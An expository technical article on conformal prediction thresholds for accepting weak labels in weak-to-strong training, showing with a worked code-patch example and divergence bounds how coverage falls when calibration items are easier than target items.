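# Conformal coverage bounds for accepting weak labels when calibration items are easier than the target items

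## What does a conformal threshold promise, and why do easy calibration items break the promise?

Conformal prediction adds an error guarantee to any predictive model's output. It returns a set of answers instead of a single one. Under one assumption about the data, the set contains the true answer with a probability the user chooses in advance, say 90%. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, though the sets will be larger. Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik described an early form in 1998, and the simpler "split" version dates from 2002 (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2026).

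We can use the same method to decide which weak labels to trust. A weak label comes from an overseer less reliable than the ground truth, such as a smaller model, an AI judge or a hurried human. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) made weak labels by training a small language model on half of a dataset and recording its predictions on the other half. They then trained a much larger model on those predictions to simulate humans supervising systems more capable than themselves. The larger model usually outperformed its supervisor but fell well short of the same model trained on true labels.

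How much the errors hurt depended on their pattern. In a simplified version of the experiment, Burns and colleagues flipped labels at random, and the student model became far more accurate than the labels it learned from. When they made the supervisor's mistakes ones the student could reproduce, the student hardly improved on the supervisor. One natural pattern of systematic error they name is doing well on easy examples and badly on hard ones. It is therefore appealing to use a gate, a rule that accepts a weak label for training or withholds it.

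Setting such a rule requires some items whose true labels are known. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, a 2026 paper on inference-time search, lists unit tests, mathematical solvers and reference solutions as things that make a correct answer easy to check. Open-ended writing and questions of preference have none of these. Better-chosen judges and better interfaces help somewhat, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes them as probably insufficient for fuzzy research tasks, because human judgement is limited. The rule is therefore calibrated on verifiable items but applied to unverifiable ones.

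Suppose a small model reads code patches and labels each "correct" or "faulty". Unit tests establish the true label for 1,000 of the patches, and the model is right on 900 of them, or 90%. A much larger set of patches has no tests and would take experts too long to check. The model is right on only 65% of that set, though nobody knows this. The user wants 90% coverage, usually written as 1 − α with α = 0.10. These numbers are invented and are not estimates of how real labellers behave.

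### From scores to a prediction set

Split conformal prediction has four steps.

1. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that is large when label y fits item x badly according to the model. If the labeller reports probabilities, one minus its probability for y will do. The score must come from data other than the calibration items.
2. Take n calibration items with known true labels and compute the score of the true label on each. Call these S₁, …, Sₙ.
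3. Sort them and pick the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. This is the threshold, q̂. If k is larger than n there is no such score, and q̂ is infinite.
4. For a new item, put into the prediction set every label whose score is at most q̂.

With 1,000 patches, (n + 1)(1 − α) = 1,001 × 0.90 = 900.9, so the threshold is the 901st smallest score. With fewer than nine calibration items at the same α, the threshold would be infinite and every set would contain every label.

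To prove this, let Sₙ₊₁ be the score of the new item's true label. The set contains that label exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q̂, where q̂ is the k-th smallest calibration score. Suppose that no two of the n + 1 scores are equal. If Sₙ₊₁ is among the k smallest, at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below it, so q̂ lies above it and the set covers the true label. Otherwise, at least k calibration scores lie below it, including q̂, and the set misses the label. If the new item is statistically the same sort of item as the calibration items, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks. The probability of coverage is then k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because k was rounded up.

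With nine calibration items and α = 0.20, for instance, k is 8. A tenth score can take any of ten ranks, and it is covered in eight of them. Ties between scores can only raise coverage. In the patch example, coverage on new tested patches would be 901/1,001, or 90.01%.

This 90% is an average over both the items and the calibration sets that the user might have drawn. Coverage could therefore be 99% on one kind of patch and 60% on another. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for independent draws without ties, coverage given one particular calibration set follows a Beta distribution. For n = 1,000 and k = 901, its standard deviation is just under one percentage point, so an unlucky draw of 1,000 patches lowers coverage by a point or two and very rarely by more.

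### The single-label gate

The simplest rule for turning a prediction set into a decision about training data is to accept the weak label when it is the only label in the set and to withhold it otherwise. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses this rule to choose between a model's prediction and a human expert, and other recent gates for AI judges and language models use related rules. A set with several labels means that the model cannot tell them apart at the chosen level. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets an empty set as marking an item too unusual for any of the classes.

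Coverage does not translate directly into accuracy among the accepted labels. If the gate accepts a wrong label, the set holds only that wrong label, so it has missed the true one. Misses have probability at most α. Therefore the share of all items that are both accepted and wrong is at most α, and

error among accepted labels ≤ α / acceptance rate.

If a gate accepts nearly every item at α = 0.10, at worst about 10% of the accepted labels are wrong. If it accepts only a quarter of the items, the same guarantee allows up to 40% of the accepted labels to be wrong. Selective gates often have much lower error rates because they tend to keep the confident labels, but the coverage guarantee alone does not establish this.

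In the patch example there are two possible labels, and the small model always picks one it gives a probability of at least 0.5. The true label's score is therefore at most 0.5 when the model is right and at least 0.5 when it is wrong. So the 900 lowest scores belong to the patches it labelled correctly, and the 901st belongs to its least confident mistake. Suppose it gave that wrong label a probability of 0.52. Then q̂ = 0.52, and a set contains both labels only when the model's confidence is 0.52 or lower. The gate accepts the model's label in every other case. When α equals the labeller's error rate, even a correctly calibrated threshold filters out very little, because accepting every label already meets the target. At α = 0.05 the threshold would be the 951st score, and the gate would withhold any label given with less confidence than the median mistake.

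Burns and colleagues tried a cruder gate, keeping only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the weak model was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were very bad, around 60% accurate, but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70% to 80%. Their cut-off came with no guarantee about the error among the labels it kept, whereas a conformal threshold comes with a guarantee if the calibration items resemble the items the gate is applied to.

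### Where selection by verifiability breaks the proof

The proof relied on one assumption, that the new score is equally likely to take every rank. This follows if the calibration and test items are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, but so are draws without replacement from a finite pool, which are not independent. Exchangeability is therefore the weaker requirement. Researchers usually get it by shuffling a dataset and splitting it at random. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robust Validation* that this habit enforces exchangeability artificially and so gives too optimistic an estimate of how a model will perform on future data.

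The 1,000 calibration patches are in the calibration set because they have tests, and the new patch is outside it because it has none. The untested patch therefore always comes last, which violates the proof's assumption that all orderings of the 1,001 patches are equally likely. A tested patch has a true-label score above 0.5 with probability 10%, and an untested patch with probability 35%. As a result, the new score ranks in roughly the top hundred about a third of the time, while the proof requires this to happen a tenth of the time.

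The threshold still stays at 0.52 because the user has no hard labels that would reveal the problem. Coverage on the untested patches is 65%, plus the small share that the model gets wrong while almost undecided. About 35% of the accepted labels are wrong. A larger calibration set would not help. Even with a million tested patches, which would remove almost all random variation in q̂, the threshold would only get closer to the right value for tested patches.

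The proof uses only the scores, so if having tests were unrelated to the scores, the gate would keep its coverage on untested patches, however much they differed in other respects. If labellers did better on unverifiable items, coverage there would exceed the target. This could happen because verifiable items are not always easy. A very hard theorem may have a proof that a computer can check, while a trivial question of taste has no checkable answer. The worry that coverage will fall short therefore rests on an empirical tendency for weak labellers to fail more where checks are missing. The tendency is plausible because what makes a task hard to check often makes it hard to answer too.

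### Two ways for hard items to differ

P denotes the distribution of verifiable items, and Q the distribution of the harder target items. The easy-to-hard shift from P to Q can take two forms that need different remedies.

A covariate shift changes the mix of items but not the relation between an item and its true label. Suppose the small model is right on 95% of short patches and 55% of long ones, whether or not they have tests. Tests for long patches take a lot of work to write, so short patches make up 87.5% of the tested patches but only 25% of the untested ones. The model's average accuracy is then 0.875 × 0.95 + 0.125 × 0.55 = 90% on tested patches and 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.55 = 65% on untested ones, even though its accuracy on short patches and on long patches is the same in both sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues use a two-group case like this to explain that the ordinary threshold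 comes out too low because the group with low scores is over-represented among the calibration items.

Even mild shifts of this type can make intervals miss their coverage target. Cauchois and colleagues fitted a random forest to each of nine regression datasets, calibrated intervals for 95% coverage, and then reweighted the test items along the direction in which the inputs varied most, without changing the relation between inputs and answers. Over 50 random splits of each dataset, coverage frequently missed 95% under small reweightings, sometimes by a wide margin.

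A conditional shift is a change in how often the label is right for items that look alike. For example, patches of the same length, in the same language, that fix the same kind of bug may come from projects with or without tests. Programmers ran the tests where they existed, so most faulty patches were never submitted, while those from projects without tests remain in the data. The small model labels both groups "correct" with equal confidence, but it is right on 90% of the tested patches and 65% of the others.

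A user can measure a covariate shift without true labels by counting the long patches in the hard pile, and can correct for it by giving long calibration patches more weight. In the conditional case, the untested patches look the same as the tested ones and receive the same confidence, so only true labels from the hard pile would reveal the drop. Adding "has tests" to each patch's description would make the difference visible, but reweighting still couldn't correct for it, because all the calibration patches have tests and none of the target patches do.

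Burns and colleagues call training on easy examples and testing on hard ones "a classic covariate shift problem". They consider their main experiments, in which a weak model supplies the labels, closer to a change in the labels themselves, and they leave open which better models the real problem. Assuming a pure covariate shift looks optimistic when items are selected by whether someone can check them, because the existence of a check tends to change what ends up being labelled.

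### Measuring the distance between easy and hard

Without knowledge of the form of the shift, one can still ask how far Q is from P. Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|,

where the sum runs over all outcomes z. It lies between 0, for identical distributions, and 1, for distributions with no outcome in common.

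TV belongs to a family, the f-divergences, which compare the distributions through their likelihood ratio Q(z)/P(z):

D_f(Q‖P) = Σ P(z) · f(Q(z)/P(z)).

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, so outcomes that are equally likely under P and Q add nothing to the divergence. Setting f(t) = ½|t − 1| gives TV, f(t) = t ln t gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ Q(z) ln(Q(z)/P(z)), and f(t) = ½(t − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence, ½ Σ (Q(z) − P(z))²/P(z). The ½ in the chi-squared divergence follows *Robust Validation*; many texts leave it out, which doubles every value.

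Two coins show how the measures behave. Coin P lands heads with probability 0.90 and coin Q with probability 0.65.

- TV is 0.90 − 0.65 = 0.25.
- KL is 0.65 · ln(0.65/0.90) + 0.35 · ln(0.35/0.10) = −0.212 + 0.438, about 0.227.
- Chi-squared is ½ · (0.25²/0.90 + 0.25²/0.10) = ½ · (0.069 + 0.625), about 0.347.

Nine tenths of the chi-squared value comes from tails, the outcome that is rare under P and common under Q. KL is also sensitive to such outcomes, but less so. It is asymmetric, and swapping the coins gives about 0.168. Here the hard distribution Q comes first.

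If heads stands for "the weak label is right", the coins represent the tested and the untested patches. By the data-processing inequality, summarising data cannot increase an f-divergence, so the divergence between the coins is at most the divergence between the full distributions of patches. For TV, this holds because every event defined on the summary is also an event on the full data. For the other f-divergences, it follows from treating a summary as a merging of outcomes. The likelihood ratio of a merged outcome is a weighted average of the ratios of the original outcomes, and the value of a convex f at an average is never more than the average of its values.

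The difference in accuracy is therefore a lower bound on the TV distance. If the labeller is right on 90% of one set of patches and 65% of another, the two sets are at least 0.25 apart in TV. In the conditional case above, the distance is exactly 0.25 if the patches are otherwise alike. In the covariate case, accuracy falls by the same amount, but the distance is 0.625, the difference between 87.5% and 25% short patches.

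The inequality also helps the user. The nonconformity score summarises an item and its true label, so any limit on the distance between the piles limits the distance between their scores too, and coverage depends only on the scores. Cauchois and colleagues therefore define the shifts they guard against by the score distribution. This matters for unverifiable items because patches with tests and patches without don't overlap at all when described in full detail, so their TV is 1 and their KL and chi-squared divergences are infinite. Their scores can still overlap heavily, and a threshold can allow for a finite distance between scores.

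## How much coverage can be lost when test items differ from calibration items?

Coverage on hard items can fall short of the target by at most the total variation distance between the scores of verifiable items and the scores of hard ones. To see why, fix the threshold at some number q. "The score is at most q" is an event, and no event's probability differs between P and Q by more than TV. Hence

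Q(score ≤ q) ≥ P(score ≤ q) − TV.

This is true for every q, so it also holds for the threshold q̂ that the calibration items produce, as long as the hard item is independent of them. Averaged over calibration sets, the probability that a new verifiable item scores at most q̂ is the ordinary coverage, which is at least 1 − α. Therefore

coverage on hard items ≥ 1 − α − TV.

Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, derive the same bound, also from the scores alone.

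In the patch example, suppose the small model's confidence when it is right has the same distribution in both piles, and so does its confidence when it is wrong. The two score distributions are then exactly 0.25 apart, which is the difference in accuracy. With a target of 90%, the bound guarantees 65% coverage on untested patches, and the gate's actual coverage there is almost exactly 65%.

The inequality for the gate changes only in its numerator. On the hard items,

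error among accepted labels ≤ (α + TV) / acceptance rate.

The gate in the example accepts nearly every label, so this bound comes to about 35%, which is also the true error. Choosing a smaller α does little to lower it. At α = 0.01 the numerator is still 0.26, because TV does not depend on α.

### Shifts that cost the full distance and shifts that cost nothing

No better bound is possible if we know only the TV distance of the shift. For example, we could swap the lowest-scoring quarter of tested patches, where the model was most confidently right, for patches on which it gives the true label a probability of zero. These new patches score 1. If no tested patch scored that high before, the new distribution is at a TV distance of exactly 0.25 from the old one. For any threshold above the lowest quarter of the old scores and below 1, coverage falls by exactly 25 percentage points.

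TV is only an upper limit on the loss of coverage, so a shift of the same size can also be harmless. If the replacement patches had slightly different scores that were still well below the threshold, TV would again be 0.25 and coverage would not change. Coverage would rise if the shift moved patches from above the threshold to below it.

The patch example comes close to the worst case at α = 0.10 because the threshold, 0.52, is very near the point where the two distributions differ most, at the boundary between right and wrong answers. At α = 0.05 the threshold is the median score of the model's wrong answers, so the gate misses half of them, or 5% of tested patches and 17.5% of untested ones. Coverage is therefore 12.5 points lower on untested patches, half the loss the bound allows.

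### Swapping one item at a time

The direct argument requires that the calibration items all follow P and that the hard item is independent of them. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) drops both requirements. Its bound holds for items with any joint distribution, including items that depend on one another or that each come from a different source.

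We can measure how far the data are from exchangeable by swapping the test item with a single calibration item. The n calibration items and the test item form a sequence, with the test item last. If the items are exchangeable, swapping the test item with the i-th calibration item leaves the distribution of the sequence unchanged. Otherwise, the swap can change the distribution, and the total variation (TV) distance dᵢ between the distributions before and after the swap measures by how much.

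This condition is much weaker than requiring the whole sequence to be nearly exchangeable. Barber and colleagues illustrate the difference with labels that equal 1 with probability 51% at even positions and 49% at odd positions. Their bound limits the loss of coverage to four percentage points, yet a long enough sequence can be distinguished almost perfectly from any exchangeable one because the alternation becomes detectable.

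Their method also lets the user trust some calibration items more than others. Each item gets a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and the test item gets a weight of 1. Dividing by the total gives

w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ).

The threshold is the smallest score at which the accumulated weight of the calibration scores reaches 1 − α. The test item's score is unknown, so its share of the weight is placed at infinity. If all weights equal 1, this is the ordinary threshold. The user must fix the weights in advance, usually based on each item's place in a sequence. Likelihood-ratio weights instead depend on the item's content and correct for a known covariate shift.

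The main theorem states that

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ dᵢ,

where the sum runs over the calibration items and dᵢ compares the sequences of scores. The original proof swaps the test item with a randomly drawn one, which also allows for models whose fit depends on the order of the data. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a shorter version for score functions that ignore the order, and a score fixed before calibration is of this kind. It runs as follows.

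1. The prediction set misses the true label exactly when the last score lies above the weighted (1 − α)-quantile of all n + 1 scores.
2. Swap the last score with the i-th. By the definition of TV, the probability of the event in step 1 changes by at most dᵢ.
3. After the swap, the i-th calibration score is in last place, which carries the largest weight. If it lies above the quantile there, it also lies above the quantile in its original place, because moving it back takes weight off it and cannot reduce the weight of the scores below it.
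4. Average over all positions i, using the weights w̃ᵢ. The first part becomes the expected total weight of the scores that lie above the weighted quantile, and this total can never exceed α. The second part is Σ w̃ᵢ dᵢ. The probability of a miss is at most their sum.

A companion theorem gives an upper bound on coverage. If no two scores are equal, coverage is less than 1 − α plus the test item's share of the weight plus the same sum Σ w̃ᵢ dᵢ. With 1,000 equally weighted patches, the test item's share is only 0.1 percentage points. A small violation of exchangeability can therefore cause only a small shortfall or a small excess, but the bounds don't determine which. In an example from Barber and colleagues, coverage falls when answers become noisier over time and rises when they become less noisy.

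### Why the general theorem can be looser

To use the theorem one needs the swap distances dᵢ. For independent items, Barber and colleagues show that

dᵢ ≤ 2·TV − TV²,

where TV is the distance between the i-th item and the test item. The proof pairs up random draws. Two distributions at distance TV can be sampled together so that the draws agree with probability 1 − TV. For the original and the swapped sequence to coincide, the draws must agree in two places, at position i and at the end. Both agree with probability (1 − TV)², and subtracting this from 1 gives the bound.

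For a TV distance of 0.25, the swap distance is at most 0.4375, which guarantees at least 46.3% coverage on untested patches. The direct argument guarantees at least 65% because it changes only the last item, whereas a swap changes the items in two positions.

How much looser this makes the bound depends on the shift. The swap distance is never less than TV, because the last position alone differs by that much. In the patch example it is exactly 0.25, since the two piles differ only in how often the model is right, and the general theorem also gives 65%. In the worst case described earlier, where confident successes became confident mistakes with scores never seen before, the swap distance reaches 0.4375, although true coverage is still 65%. The direct bound is the one to use when all calibration items come from one source and the hard item is independent of them, as in the simplest version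 of the weak-label problem.

### Measuring the distance between scores

Barber and colleagues stress that a bound based on scores can be much tighter than one based on raw items. In the covariate version of the patch example, the raw items are 0.625 apart, so a bound based on them guarantees only 27.5% coverage. If confidence again depends only on whether the model is right, the scores are 0.25 apart, so the bound based on scores guarantees 65%.

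The gap can be even wider. In one of their examples, the answer is a linear function of the inputs plus noise, and each input is correlated with the one before it. A swap breaks this correlation, so the raw sequences before and after it stay a fixed distance apart however many items there are. The swap barely changes the prediction errors of a least-squares fit, and the distance between the two error sequences shrinks towards zero as the number of items grows.

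Even the TV distance between scores includes differences that cannot affect coverage. Every event in the direct argument has the form "the score is at most q". It is therefore enough to compare the two distributions on events of this form, and the largest difference there is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance:

KS = max over q of |P(score ≤ q) − Q(score ≤ q)|.

Paul and Kuchibhotla (2026), in *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics*, prove that if the scores are independent and continuous and the calibration scores share one distribution, coverage is at least 1 − α − KS, where KS is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the calibration and test score distributions. This distance is never larger than the total variation (TV) distance. They also sharpen the bound for arbitrary, possibly dependent scores by comparing the original sequence with the average of all its swapped versions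 instead of with each one separately.

Paul and Kuchibhotla construct an extreme case in which total variation (TV) distance is useless. The i-th of m calibration scores always equals (i − ½)/m, so the scores are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, and the test score is uniform on the same interval. A uniform draw hits any given point with probability zero, so every calibration score is at the maximum TV distance of 1 from the test score. The simpler form of the TV bound for independent items doubles this distance, so it allows a coverage loss approaching 200 percentage points. But the calibration scores as a group are spread out just as the test score is, and with m = 1,000 the ordinary threshold, the 901st score, covers 90.05%. Their Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) bound for calibration scores with differing distributions requires the 935th score instead and guarantees at least 89.85% coverage.

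Something similar could happen with weak labels if one interface rounded the labeller's confidence to whole percentages and another did not. The two piles would have almost no exact scores in common, so TV would be close to 1, while KS would be no larger than the share of scores within one rounding step. But when there are two possible labels, KS is still at least the difference in accuracy between the piles, because the share of scores below 0.5 is the labeller's accuracy. In the patch example KS is 0.25, the same as TV.

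KS is also easier to estimate. Correia and Louizos call it impractical to estimate TV without knowing both distributions' densities, whereas samples are enough to compare cumulative distributions. They use this comparison to bound the coverage gap averaged over every α from 0 to 1. That average can understate the gap at the single α someone uses. In the patch example the average is 12.5 points, half the gap at α = 0.10. The bound also requires true labels for some hard items, and those labels are scarce here. A second version of the bound uses unlabelled items and the fact that the true label's score must lie between the lowest and highest scores of all possible labels. Correia and Louizos acknowledge that this version may be fairly loose.

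### A bound that shrinks with α

The bounds so far add a fixed amount to the miss rate, so they are least useful to someone who wants very few errors. Barber and colleagues also give a bound that multiplies α, using Huber's model from robust statistics, in which most of the data come from the target distribution and a fraction ε is arbitrary contamination.

Applied to weak labels, the model says that a share 1 − ε of the verifiable items is distributed exactly like the hard items. The easy items are the contamination. Any event then has a probability under P of at least 1 − ε times its probability under Q. Apply this to the event that the set misses the true label. Misses on verifiable items have probability at most α, so

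miss rate on hard items ≤ α / (1 − ε).

With ε = 0.25 and α = 0.10, the miss rate is at most 13.3%. Barber and colleagues prove a weighted version for independent items that may have different distributions.

The value of ε can be much larger than TV. In the patch example, wrong answers make up 35% of the untested pile and 10% of the tested pile, so they are 3.5 times as common in the untested pile. The largest group of tested patches that matches the untested pile is therefore 1/3.5, or 28.6%, of the tested pile. It would contain all 100 wrong answers and about 186 of the 900 correct ones. This makes ε about 0.71, and the bound on the miss rate is 3.5 × α. The table compares this bound with the additive bound, leaving out the small effects of a finite calibration set.

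| α | Additive bound on misses | Multiplicative bound on misses | Actual misses on untested patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 45% | 70% | 42.2% |
| 0.10 | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| 0.05 | 30% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 0.01 | 26% | 3.5% | 3.5% |

Below α = 0.10 the multiplicative bound is better, and in this example it is exact because the model's mistakes on untested patches are assumed to be no more confident than its mistakes on tested ones. If very confident mistakes were seven times as common among untested patches as among tested ones, the bound would be 7 × α.

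This approach is weak when some scores occur only among hard items. Barber and colleagues note that ε is always at least as large as TV and can equal 1 when TV is tiny. If one kind of confident mistake affects one hard item in a thousand but never occurs among verifiable items, the multiplicative bound becomes uninformative, while the additive bound rises by a tenth of a percentage point. Choosing between the bounds therefore requires judging whether every kind of mistake made on hard items also occurs, at least occasionally, among verifiable items.

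### What weighting achieves in experiments

Barber and colleagues tested their weights on data that change over time. They used full conformal prediction, which refits the model with each candidate answer included, so it needs no separate calibration set. Each simulation generated 2,000 answers as a linear function of four inputs plus noise. The function stayed fixed, changed abruptly twice, or drifted steadily. After the first 100 points, the methods predicted each new answer from all the earlier ones, with a coverage target of 90%. Each earlier item got 1% less weight than the one after it.

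They then used electricity prices and demand in two Australian states to predict how much power passed between the states, with 3,444 time points from ELEC2, a dataset covering 1996 to 1999. As a control, they repeated the experiment with the points in random order, which makes them exchangeable. The table gives average coverage, with the average width of the prediction intervals in brackets. In the last column, the regression that makes the predictions gives recent items more weight as well.

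| Data | Ordinary threshold | Weighted threshold | Weighted threshold and regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, no change | 90.0% (3.31) | 90.7% (3.39) | 90.7% (3.42) |
| Simulation, two abrupt changes | 83.5% (5.99) | 88.4% (6.83) | 90.6% (4.13) |
| Simulation, steady drift | 83.8% (3.73) | 88.8% (4.29) | 90.7% (3.45) |
| Electricity, original order | 85.2% (0.565) | 89.0% (0.606) | 89.3% (0.527) |
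| Electricity, random order | 89.9% (0.639) | 90.8% (0.652) | 90.8% (0.663) |

Weighting the threshold recovered most of the lost coverage but widened the intervals. Weighting the regression too improved the model's predictions, which narrowed the intervals again. When nothing had changed between calibration and test, the weights did not reduce coverage, as the theory predicts. On the electricity data, the ordinary method fell well below its target for a long stretch in the middle of the period, when the answers were noisier. The average over the whole period does not show this drop.

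In all of these experiments, the true answer arrived soon after each prediction, so there were always recent items that resembled the next one. With unverifiable items, no such answers arrive. Barber and colleagues came closer to that situation in a third experiment, where they used 1,119 US counties in the Eastern time zone to predict how the Democratic vote changed between 2016 and 2020 in the other 1,957. This imitates election night, when the counties that report first are not a random sample, much as verifiable items are not a random sample of all items. They weighted each training county by how similar its 2016 population was to that of the county being predicted.

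The ordinary method covered 74.3% of the test counties. Weighting the threshold raised coverage to 82.0%, and weighting the regression as well raised it to 84.0%. With a different regression method, the three figures were 78.2%, 83.6% and 83.5%. Even with weighting, coverage stayed at least six points below the target, although the experimenters had detailed information about every test county.

### Can weights help with an unverifiable pile?

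Suppose first that every calibration item is equally far from the hard items, with the same swap distance d. If W is the sum of the weights, the theorem limits the coverage gap to d × W/(1 + W). For 1,000 patches at full weight and d = 0.25, the limit is 25.0 percentage points. A smaller W lowers this bound but increases the test item's share of the weight, 1/(1 + W), and that share is placed at infinity. Once it exceeds α, the threshold is infinite and every prediction set contains every label. At α = 0.10 this happens when W drops below 9, where the bound is still 22.5 points. Weighting can therefore reduce the bound by at most a tenth before the gate stops accepting any labels.

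Even this small gain comes entirely from wider sets. A weight of 0.02 for each patch moves the threshold from the 901st score to the 945th and lowers the bound on lost coverage to 23.8 points. A weight of 0.009 moves it to the highest of the 1,000 scores, so the gate accepts only labels in which the model is more confident than it was in its most confident mistake. Using equal weights below 1 is equivalent to choosing a higher threshold in advance, and the direct bound guarantees more coverage at that threshold. The 945th score covers 94.4% of tested patches and so at least 69.4% of untested ones, while the weighted theorem guarantees 66.2%.

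Weighting calibration items helps when some are closer to the target than others. In Barber and colleagues' model of drift, an item's TV distance from the test item grows by at most δ with each step into the past. If weights shrink by a factor ρ at each step, the coverage gap is at most 2δ/(1 − ρ). With δ = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.99, this bound is two percentage points. Equal weights on 1,000 items would give a bound of ten points.

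Calibration items can be weighted by difficulty instead of time. Suppose the tested patches come in three batches: 600 easy patches whose scores are 0.30 in TV from those of the hard pile, 300 medium ones at 0.15, and 100 difficult ones at 0.05. With equal weights, the bound on swap distances for independent items allows a coverage gap of up to 39.9 percentage points. Weights of 0.02, 0.2 and 1 reduce this to 18.8 points. Discarding the first two batches reduces it to 9.7 points, and applying the direct bound to the remaining 100 patches gives 5 points. However, coverage varies more between calibration sets when they are smaller. Its standard deviation is about three points with 100 patches, compared with one point with 1,000.

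A hundred checked items from near the edge of what anyone can check may therefore be more useful than any number of easy ones, provided some of them really are close to the hard items. Barber and colleagues also analyse the case where the data distribution changed suddenly, and perhaps completely, k steps ago. With weights that shrink by a factor ρ per step, the coverage gap is at most ρᵏ, which is about five percentage points for ρ = 0.99 and k = 300. If the boundary between verifiable and unverifiable items is a sudden change of this kind, every calibration item comes before the change, so k is 0 and the bound is 100 percentage points.

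Barber and colleagues' coverage guarantee holds without any assumption about the data, but they call it meaningless when the bound on the coverage gap is extremely large. Choosing sensible weights takes only a rough idea of how the data deviate from exchangeability. But they say that no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions if the test item comes from a distribution that bears no resemblance to the calibration data. They leave open whether one could tell from the data that the gap is likely to be large.

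Paul and Kuchibhotla are more sceptical, calling the practical value of such corrections for conformal prediction debatable. The coverage loss would vanish as the calibration set grows only if the calibration and test distributions also moved closer together.

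## How strict must the threshold be to hold within a chosen divergence?

The coverage bounds limit how far coverage can fall at a given threshold. Someone who needs 90% coverage on the hard items can also use them in reverse, to find how far to raise the threshold. If the score distributions of hard and verifiable items differ by at most r in total variation distance, a threshold that covers 90% + r of verifiable items covers at least 90% of hard ones. With r = 0.05 and 1,000 tested patches, the threshold moves from the 901st score to the 951st. With r = 0.10, it would have to cover every verifiable item, which cannot be guaranteed from a finite sample of scores.

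Cauchois and colleagues solve the same problem for other f-divergences, some of which give a finite threshold even when the shift is too large for TV to give one. The user chooses a divergence and a limit ρ, the largest divergence of Q from P at which the threshold must still hold. The method needs no other knowledge of the hard items.

### The worst-case quantile

Let P and Q now stand for the score distributions of verifiable and hard items. All the distributions Q with D_f(Q‖P) ≤ ρ form a "ball" around P. For any one of them, the smallest threshold with coverage 1 − α is its (1 − α)-quantile. A threshold that works for all of them must be at least as large as the largest of these quantiles:

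worst-case quantile = max of Quantile(1 − α; Q) over all Q with D_f(Q‖P) ≤ ρ.

(Strictly, this is a supremum, because the maximum may not be attained.) The ball contains infinitely many distributions of every shape, so a direct search won't work. Cauchois and colleagues' Proposition 1 reduces the problem to a calculation about two coins.

Fix a threshold q. Let β be the share of verifiable items with scores up to q, and z the share of hard items. If we record only whether each score is covered or missed, P becomes a coin with probability β and Q a coin with probability z. The divergence between the coins is

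β · f(z/β) + (1 − β) · f((1 − z)/(1 − β)).

The argument then has three steps.

1. Merging outcomes cannot increase an f-divergence. For every Q in the ball, the divergence between the coins is therefore at most ρ.
2. Every z that meets this limit belongs to some Q in the ball. To build it, start from P, multiply the probability of every score up to q by z/β, and multiply the probability of every score above q by (1 − z)/(1 − β). The likelihood ratio is constant on each side of q, so merging loses nothing and the full divergence equals the divergence between the coins.
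3. The lowest coverage that any Q in the ball can have at this threshold is therefore the smallest z for which the divergence between the coins is at most ρ. Call it g(β).

With a chi-squared budget of 0.1, for example, a threshold that covers 95% of verifiable items covers at least 85.3% of hard ones, so g(0.95) = 0.853.

The function g depends on the divergence and the budget but not on the shape of P. It also rises with β, so requiring g(β) ≥ 1 − α is the same as requiring β to reach some fixed level. That level is g⁻¹(1 − α), where g⁻¹(τ) is the largest β with g(β) ≤ τ. The worst-case quantile is therefore an ordinary quantile of P at a higher level:

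robust level L = g⁻¹(1 − α).

A binary search between 1 − α and 1 finds L in a few lines of code. For KL and α = 0.10, L is the β at which 0.9 · ln(0.9/β) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/(1 − β)) equals ρ. The same L works for every labeller and score function.

### Using a finite calibration set

The user has n scores and does not know P itself. Cauchois and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers this case if the calibration scores are independent draws from P and the hard item is independent of them. Suppose the threshold is the L-quantile of the n scores and the true divergence of Q from P is ρ*. Then

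coverage on hard items ≥ g*(⌈nL⌉/(n + 1)),

where g* is the function g computed with ρ* in place of ρ.

The proof combines the two-coin result with the rank argument for ordinary conformal prediction. For a given calibration set, the threshold covers a share F of verifiable items, and so at least a share g*(F) of hard ones. Because g* is convex, the average of g*(F) over calibration sets is at least the value of g* at the average F. By the rank argument, the average F is at least ⌈nL⌉/(n + 1).

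If the true divergence is within the budget, the guaranteed coverage falls short of 1 − α by at most L · g′(L)/(n + 1), where g′ is the slope of g. For a KL budget of 0.1 and 1,000 patches, this bound is 0.27 percentage points. The slope becomes very large as L approaches 1. At a KL budget of 0.5, g′(L) is about 63, and the shortfall with 1,000 patches could be several percentage points.

Cauchois and colleagues remove the shortfall with a correction. They replace α by a slightly smaller value αₙ, chosen so that 1 − αₙ = g((1 + 1/n) · L). The method then applies g⁻¹ to this value, which undoes g, so the correction comes down to a simple rule: take the k-th smallest calibration score, with

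k = ⌈(n + 1) · L⌉.

This is the ordinary conformal procedure with L in place of 1 − α. With a KL budget of 0.1 and 1,000 patches, k is 985.

The guarantee still holds only on average over calibration sets. For k = 985 and n = 1,000, the threshold's coverage of verifiable items has a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. In the worst case within the budget, this becomes about 1.1 points on hard items after applying g, which is roughly the standard deviation of an ordinary threshold's coverage on verifiable items.

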